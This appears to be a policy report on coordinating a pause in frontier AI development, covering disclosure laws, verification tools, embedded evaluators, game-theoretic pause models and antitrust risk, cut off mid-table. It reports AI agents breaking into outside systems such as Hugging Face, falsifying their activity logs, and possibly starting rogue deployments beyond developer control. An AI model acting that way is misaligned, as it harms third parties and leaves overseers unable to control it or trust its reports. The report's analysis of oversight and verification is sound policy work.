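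Before training a model, a developer can report its plans and forecasts. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) also asks each company that signs it to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to justify it. Such forecasts would give other developers and governments months to prepare, though under the code they go to the EU's AI Office in confidence.

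Disclosure before internal use is more useful for coordination. At that point the developer has test results, but the model has not yet helped build its successor, so rivals can respond before the developer's lead grows.

Disclosure at release is the easiest to enforce because releases are public. But it may come months after the developer starts using the model, and it does not cover models that are never released.

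In the case of OpenAI's agents, about two months passed between the first signs and disclosure. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A disclosure rule tied to release would not have required even this late acknowledgement, because the main model involved was never meant for release.

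The detail and timing of disclosure can vary by recipient. In one workable arrangement, a developer would send full results to an intermediary or a government office before using the model internally, send rivals a threshold notice within a few days, and publish a summary at release.

### What companies publish now

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model's dangerous abilities comes from its system card, a document describing the developer's tests, their results and the model's safeguards. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, and they choose most of the tests.

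Anthropic has gone further by publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. This estimate, the R&D Automation Index, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. Even so, the index gives rivals and governments a warning that no system card would, because it covers work inside the company between releases. Rivals may also conclude from it that they have to automate their own research faster.

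### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some of this disclosure, and the EU code gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The table covers the largest developers. The California terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, and the New York terms come from the bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

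| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| At release | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | Confidential Model Report to the AI Office before release |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule the state accepts | Lighter tests at set points during development |
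| Incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York alone requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and penalizes them $1,000 for each day they fail to do so.

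Signing the EU code is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The two-day reporting deadline applies even when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

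When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators won back the shorter deadline and the duty to report on reasonable belief. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

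The Hugging Face break-in shows what difference this might make. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July. If the event counted as an incident, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI went public before either date. But New York could have argued that the reporting period began in May, when engineers saw the traffic, if what they knew then was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

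The break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident. In both states, three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category might apply because OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test fits that description.

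In both states, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. A foreign company could therefore steal the most capable model in the world without triggering a report. This is a serious omission for an agreement to slow down, because the thief would become a new competitor at the frontier. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

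Legislators in both states also cut the fines. California's maximum had been $10 million. New York's legislature had passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it could easily afford to pay a fine to keep a commercially valuable secret. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

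Both state laws fine large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable. But a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. It can also weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

### Disclosing who can stop a model

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers start by disclosing how they make decisions, rather than their models' capabilities. Each company would publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

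To stop companies from answering with general statements of support, the paper requires every answer to contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them
- a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has.

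For each new generation of models, the company would also publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. One model might take 150 days to build and 60 to review, and the next might take 75 days to build and 90 to review. A slow review does not prove that a model is unsafe, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the two times only as a warning. It matters more whether the company starts the next model before it has dealt with the problems found in the last one, so they want each developer to state in advance what it must finish before it takes the next step.

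A company can adopt this scheme without waiting for its rivals, because it loses less by going first than it would under capability disclosure or a gate. It reveals no test scores or methods, and it can keep working at full speed. In the payoff table at the start of this report, a developer that paces alone drops from 1 to 0, while one that publishes its decision rules and keeps racing stays close to 1, with a small loss from paperwork and perhaps embarrassment.

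The proposal is easy for companies to adopt, but this is also its main limitation. A company can publish everything and still race, so its answers do little to convince a rival that it is pacing. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and describe publication as a first step, to be followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop the work, and then by a law. The scheme also reveals a little about capabilities, since a rival that sees build times fall from 150 days to 75 learns how fast the company now moves. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have an interest in the scheme's adoption.

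### What disclosure costs

Developers' greatest fear about disclosure is losing secrets. Bucknall and colleagues say shared test methods could help a rival state in two ways. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can directly improve the rival's models, and a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. They consider it safer to share software for running tests and tests of less sensitive qualities, such as a tendency to produce false or biased content. They also note early work on secure environments that keep test data private.

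A published account of how a model broke into a network may also show criminals which defences are weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that even disclosures about decision-making can help criminals, because a chart of who can halt a model shows whom to pressure.

The state laws limit these harms by letting developers redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Both states exempt reports on incidents and internal use from public-records requests.

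Disclosure can also push competitors to speed up. In the example of developers A and B, B learns from A's notice of crossing the threshold that the goal is within reach, and that alone may lead B to put more money into the same ability.

Staff time is a smaller burden, but it falls on people with scarce skills. A large developer that follows the normal schedule in both states must submit eight summaries on internal use a year, though it might be able to use the same document for both. It must also write a public report for each new model and a separate one for the EU. When an incident occurs, the engineers who have to contain it are often the only ones who can explain it to a regulator, and New York gives them 72 hours to do so. New York also charges large developers to fund the office that receives their reports. These burdens are trivial for OpenAI or Google but could matter to a smaller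 company, and both states require less of developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

### How disclosure fails

A developer can report truthfully and still omit important information. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risk assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so they don't have to report tests that those frameworks leave out. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who report dangers to the authorities, which makes selective reporting riskier for the company. The EU code gives regulators more information, because signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it.

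Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a developer sends a summary every 13 weeks and starts using a new model internally on a random day between summaries. The next summary is due 6.5 weeks later on average. About 85% of the time, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research would end before the summary arrived. Thirteen weeks is also nearly twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically spends at the top of the field. A duty to report each new internal deployment within a few days would fix most of this problem with little added burden.

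Even prompt and honest figures may not be comparable. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI research in August. Readers would think automation was nearly complete if they saw only the first figure, but at an early stage if they saw only the second. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, a level on its own scale rather than a percentage. Nobody can tell from these disclosures which company has automated more of its research. Common definitions would help, and incident reports are closest to having them. The European Commission published a standard form for serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

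The most basic way disclosure can fail is that the recipients do nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and can pass them on to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a model. A regulator that has strong powers may still not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

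### Whether publicity is enough

Some people hope that disclosure can slow developers even when no one has the power to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that commercial pressure could do this. A hospital or bank has to be able to defend the decisions it makes with AI, so it should prefer a supplier that can show who checked the model and who could have stopped it. Large investment funds own shares in both the AI developers and thousands of companies that use their models, so they have reason to ask for the same evidence. Lawmakers can step in if the evidence is poor. Careful developers would then win business, and the others would have to copy them. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' view, this will happen only if buyers, insurers and investors ask for the evidence and act on it.

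The clearest success for public disclosure in 2026 came when OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour, which led its rival Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, without any agreement between the two companies. Within days, Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, and it later found a fourth.

Customers have done less. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra despite publicly rating them Critical for cybersecurity. Many organisations don't keep track of the AI they use. In a 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A seller of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

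Investors seem to have pushed in the opposite direction. Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues quote. Much of that money is committed years ahead, and the company needs fast growth to pay for it. The Hugging Face break-in didn't scare investors away from OpenAI either. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

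OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, and publicity may have played a part. But the company had also just discovered that it could not contain its own agents, which was reason enough to stop. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Anthropic's delay in November is similarly ambiguous because it followed both months of public argument about pacing and the company's own decision to raise its standards.

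Lawmakers have responded slowly to publicity. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. An inquiry can embarrass a company and lead to a law, but it does not stop a training run. The EU can already do more with what it learns. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would not by itself stop the developer from using the model internally to build the next one.

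## Checking that the parties keep to the agreement

Developers cannot see the test logs, data centres and unreleased models that would show whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. Verification, the parties' means of checking on one another, has to be fast as well as accurate, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model an agreement can fail if breaches stay hidden for too long.

### What each mechanism requires

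For a gate, a checker has to establish three things:

- The developer ran the tests properly. A model scores lower if testers give it few attempts or poor tools, so a developer that wants to avoid a pause can test half-heartedly. An outsider can catch this by repeating the test.
- The tested model is the one in use. A checker can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and later compare it with the model that staff are using. The fingerprint does not cover the tools and safeguards around the model, and the checker needs a new one after every update.
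- The work really stopped. A halt to a large training run is fairly easy to confirm, because such a run occupies a great many chips. A halt to internal use is much harder to confirm. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

Anyone checking a disclosure has to establish that the developer left out nothing important, which is hard even for the developer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and initially found three of its four known cases of unauthorised access. If each case sat in a single record, an evaluator who read 1,000 records at random would have had a 3% chance of seeing any of the four, and would have had to read more than half of the records for a 95% chance.

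Complete disclosure is harder to verify than a halt to large-scale training. An inspector can count the chips and electricity that a secret training run uses, but an omitted test result leaves no physical trace, and the inspector may not know that the test took place. Evaluation gates have the same problem, because a gate closes only if somebody reports the result that should close it.

### The tools

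| Tool | What it can detect | How soon | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Weak tests, swapped models, unreported internal use | Within days if they see live records | Unreleased models, research methods, staff conversations |
| Compute accounting | Large training runs missing from the declared total | At the end of each accounting period | How a company divides its chips between customers and research |
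| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips, or chips running that should be off | On the day of a visit | The location and layout of sites, some of them military |
| Checks on what chips are running | Training disguised as permitted work | Almost at once, if the method works | The type of work on each chip, and perhaps the work itself |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Unpredictable | Whatever the employee knows |

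The times are rough and follow from how each tool works, since nobody has yet used these tools to enforce a pause.

Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer declares. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 67 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained 5 million chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a secret training run would take 14 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the California and New York laws apply. A monthly audit would catch it long before then. But the unexplained hours could be enough to improve an existing model, so compute accounting is better at detecting the training of large new models than further training of existing ones.

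The accounts can be only as accurate as the count of chips. Barnett proposes that new chips carry a tamper-resistant device that reports their location, and that the chips stop working without it. Inspectors can visit declared sites, and satellite images, power supplies and sales records help them find undeclared ones. They would have some warning of a new site, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. They would have no such warning if a developer diverted chips from an existing site.

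To tell training from permitted use, a monitor has to examine what the chips are doing, ideally without seeing the customer's data or the developer's methods. Barnett says the mechanisms for doing this are still at an early stage and need to withstand attacks by states. If the parties don't trust these mechanisms, they can let one another see all the work on their chips, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off is the simplest to check, but it ends the income from serving customers.

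Whistleblowers cost little and can reveal what a company is trying to hide. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. He also suggests interviewing these researchers regularly. However, an agreement can't ensure that a whistleblower will come forward when needed, and staff who fear for their jobs may stay silent.

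### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of verification across rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

According to URIBurner's machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside their developer's control. It also found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies (METR, *june 2026 progress report*, 2026).

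METR's method suits an agreement on restraint better than a system card does, because it assessed each company instead of a single model and covered models that the public had not seen. METR considers regular assessments of this kind much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than a review of one model at release. The method also lets companies withhold information from readers while someone who has seen it tells them whether it matters. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

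The pilot would have been too slow to check compliance with a pause. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, which is longer than a leading model typically stays at the top of the field. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR relied partly on their own answers. Less than two months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits METR's warning, but the warning alone did not prevent it.

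### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedding evaluators would replace such snapshots with lasting access. Amodei pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

OpenAI's earlier dealings with outside investigators show why the length of their access matters. For the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation had two days on site and later four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

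On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems for safety, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI can withhold information and approves the staff they may speak to |
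| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitors and debugs training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot.

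Under the rule on conversations with staff, Apollo Research may publish something an OpenAI employee said only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so OpenAI cannot easily hide that it is withholding information. OpenAI can also ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

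Critics say the assessors have much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent inquiry would give the company less say over what the assessors may examine.

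The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For an agreement between developers, this gap matters most. An assessor who sees only one training run or one set of tests could not confirm to a rival that OpenAI had stopped all the work a gate required it to stop. The pilots could still build the trust and working methods that such a check would need.

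Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. METR and other non-profit evaluators planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic.

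METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, though it accepts free access and computing credits from them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even with this money it could not place large teams inside several developers at once. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an evaluator that a developer does pay would lose business after an unfavourable report.

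### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties.

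OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing what the employees shared. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face and later said that the terms of the November pilots would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

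Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators. An agreement could reduce this reluctance by listing what any employee may tell an evaluator without permission, and by letting the evaluator report any punishment that follows. The list would also protect the company, because staff would know which secrets they still had to keep.

### Why a pause between countries gets harder to keep

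Developers in one country can share an evaluator or answer to one regulator, but rival governments have to watch each other for a breakout, a secret advance made to gain a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan shows why watching for a breakout gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Both sides stop capability research but keep installing chips, so a government that later breaks the agreement can advance faster than it could have at the start.

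In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Because four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, research capacity doubles every 12 months. Suppose two equal countries pause, and a breakout becomes decisive once it covers the ground that full-speed development would have covered in the first Δ months. If one country breaks out in month d of the pause, the other has

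w(d) = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

months to respond, where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, or ln 2 ÷ 12.

If Δ is 12, a year of full-speed research from the start of the pause amounts to 17.3 months of work at the initial capacity, because capacity doubles during that year. A country that breaks out a year into the pause already has twice the initial capacity and does the same work in 7.0 months.

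Monitoring must be better when there is less time to respond to a breakout. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the probability that it catches a breakout within the w months available is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race, which also follows if a breakout is caught in time. A breakout is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is at least 32%, which requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

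| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country | Will they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.03 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 7.0 | 0.05 | 1.47 | Yes |
| 24 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 2.68 | No |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 19.4 | No |

The last row and the costs follow from Gan's formulas. The two countries stop being willing to pay in month 12.4. If one country is six months behind and learns much from the other, this happens in month 18.9. It happens in month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months, or if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, and in month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved.

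The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a longer pause than any of these. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is conducted openly.

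If chips kept multiplying as in Gan's model, each side would have about 16 days to respond to a breakout by the end of a five-year pause (month 60). Quarterly inspections would then be useless, and monitoring would have to be almost continuous. It would also have to be about 13 times cheaper than in the example for both sides to accept it. The comparison is loose, because Gan's countries pause at a lower level of capability than Plan A's. Still, it suggests that Plan A should limit the number of chips as well as their use. Stopping the growth of research capacity would remove one reason the time to respond shrinks.

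The parties could also schedule an earlier restart, tighten the standard for detection each year, or commit both countries to the same safety research. In the example with a six-month gap, the shared research commitment makes keeping the agreement more valuable, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of detection leaves a cheater worse off on average, but it is low for a matter this serious, because a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. The threat to restart also has to be believable. With the much higher risks of Gan's own scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

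### Whether restraint at home hands China the lead

Alaga and Schuett said that pauses would be short, in answer to the objection that China would catch up. We can test that answer with Gan's model, in which a leading country stops and a follower does not.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, then

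catch-up time = current lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If the leader is six months ahead and u is 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It would need six months if it learned nothing from the leader and kept its present speed. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives about 14 months in the first case and about seven in the second.

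Anthropic's six-week delay and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed would therefore leave the United States ahead in either case, but with a smaller lead. In the 12-month case, a three-month halt closes about 40% of the capability gap because the follower learns fastest at the beginning.

The objection is much stronger against long or strict limits. The common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, and under it a racing foreign rival would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leader has to use at least about 0.85% for capability research. The worldwide probability of catastrophe is then 72%, not far below the 80% of a full race. Raising the share to 2.5% lowers the probability to 57%.

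The timing of restraint matters as well. Gan tests a risk ceiling that slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly danger below a set level. The ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own models but raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it takes effect late, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up having done less safety research. Gan did not model an evaluation gate, but a gate that closes only at a high level of danger could have the same problem if it bound only one country.

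By contrast, a 12-month halt at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If both countries carry on to the end, the halt lowers it only from 99% to 94%. A short domestic pause therefore need not mean losing the lead, but most of its benefit may depend on what China does next.

The size of the cushion depends on an assumption about diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. If Chinese developers rely less on American work than Gan assumes, they would catch up sooner. American policy can also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for instance through better protection of research secrets, adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of Chinese developers' research capacity adds 1.3 months.

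### How the means of checking wear away

By the time governments want a verified pause, they may no longer be able to run one. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could happen with a ban on training above a set amount of computing power.

A regime that counts AI chips works best while a few factories make the chips and most of them sit in a few large data centres, as is the case now. Smuggling, sales to many small buyers and secret stockpiles would each leave more chips uncounted. Better methods for training one model across many small sites would make those uncounted chips more useful to a party breaking the agreement.

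Progress in training methods also shrinks the sites that inspectors have to find. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need only 100 after about six years at the slowest rate, or after 20 months at the fastest. A long pause would therefore also need limits on research, which are harder to verify than limits on chips, and harder still once AI can do the research.

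Once a developer has trained a model too dangerous to use, it has no way to prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights may fill about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies. Inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, so Barnett argues that a pause should begin before such a model exists. A gate triggered by a dangerous test result would start the pause only after the model had been trained.

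Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible. A state's refusal to accept inspectors is easier to undo, since governments can change their minds. Nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so he recommends that governments start early with measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and requiring developers to report capabilities. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less for arrangements that rely on liability or on companies' reports. Developers that only want to exchange test results could begin without it, but governments would need it before starting a pause lasting years.

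## Making an agreement lawful and enforceable

Checking on rivals achieves little if the agreement is illegal or if nobody can punish a breach. In the United States, the features that help enforce a pause also make it easier to challenge in court.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. A coordinated pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

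Under the rule of reason, a case has three steps. Suppose developers A and B agree that both will halt for a month whenever either one's model breaks into a test network. A customer who sues must first show that the halt substantially harmed competition, for instance by delaying better models. The developers must then show a benefit to competition, perhaps that people buy more AI when they trust it. The customer can still win by showing that a less restrictive approach, such as joint testing with each developer choosing its own dates, would have worked as well.

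Safety may not count as a benefit at the second step. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat a monitored pause triggered by test results more leniently, because AI risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the loss.

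Those damages could be large. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an unlawful six-month slowdown made the service worth 10% less to them. Their loss is $120 million, and the award is three times that, or $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

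On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs treat the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance of a deal, but don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

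The plaintiffs cite public statements of support, which are weak evidence of an agreement. They also cite the July employee statement, but it asked for government action, which competitors may generally seek together. Besides proving an agreement, the plaintiffs must show that it harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed it because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers might similarly have to prove that they would have had better models sooner without the agreement.

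The wording of a pact could affect how a court classifies it. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by stressing the slowdown. They could have presented later releases as a side effect of shared safety protocols. That framing would bring in the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. But the project has to be real, and the delay can last no longer than the project requires.

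### The shelter for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 protects joint research in two ways. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days pays only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it is found liable.

Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The Act's definitions exclude agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. Two developers could use the Act to build a shared hacking test, but not to stop each other from training models. The definitions also exclude exchanges of sales or marketing information that the venture does not need.

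### Which designs carry the most risk

The table ranks designs from least to most legal risk under US law. It draws on Felstead's analysis of Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing, and on the distinctions between kinds of information in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Design | Legal risk | Reason |
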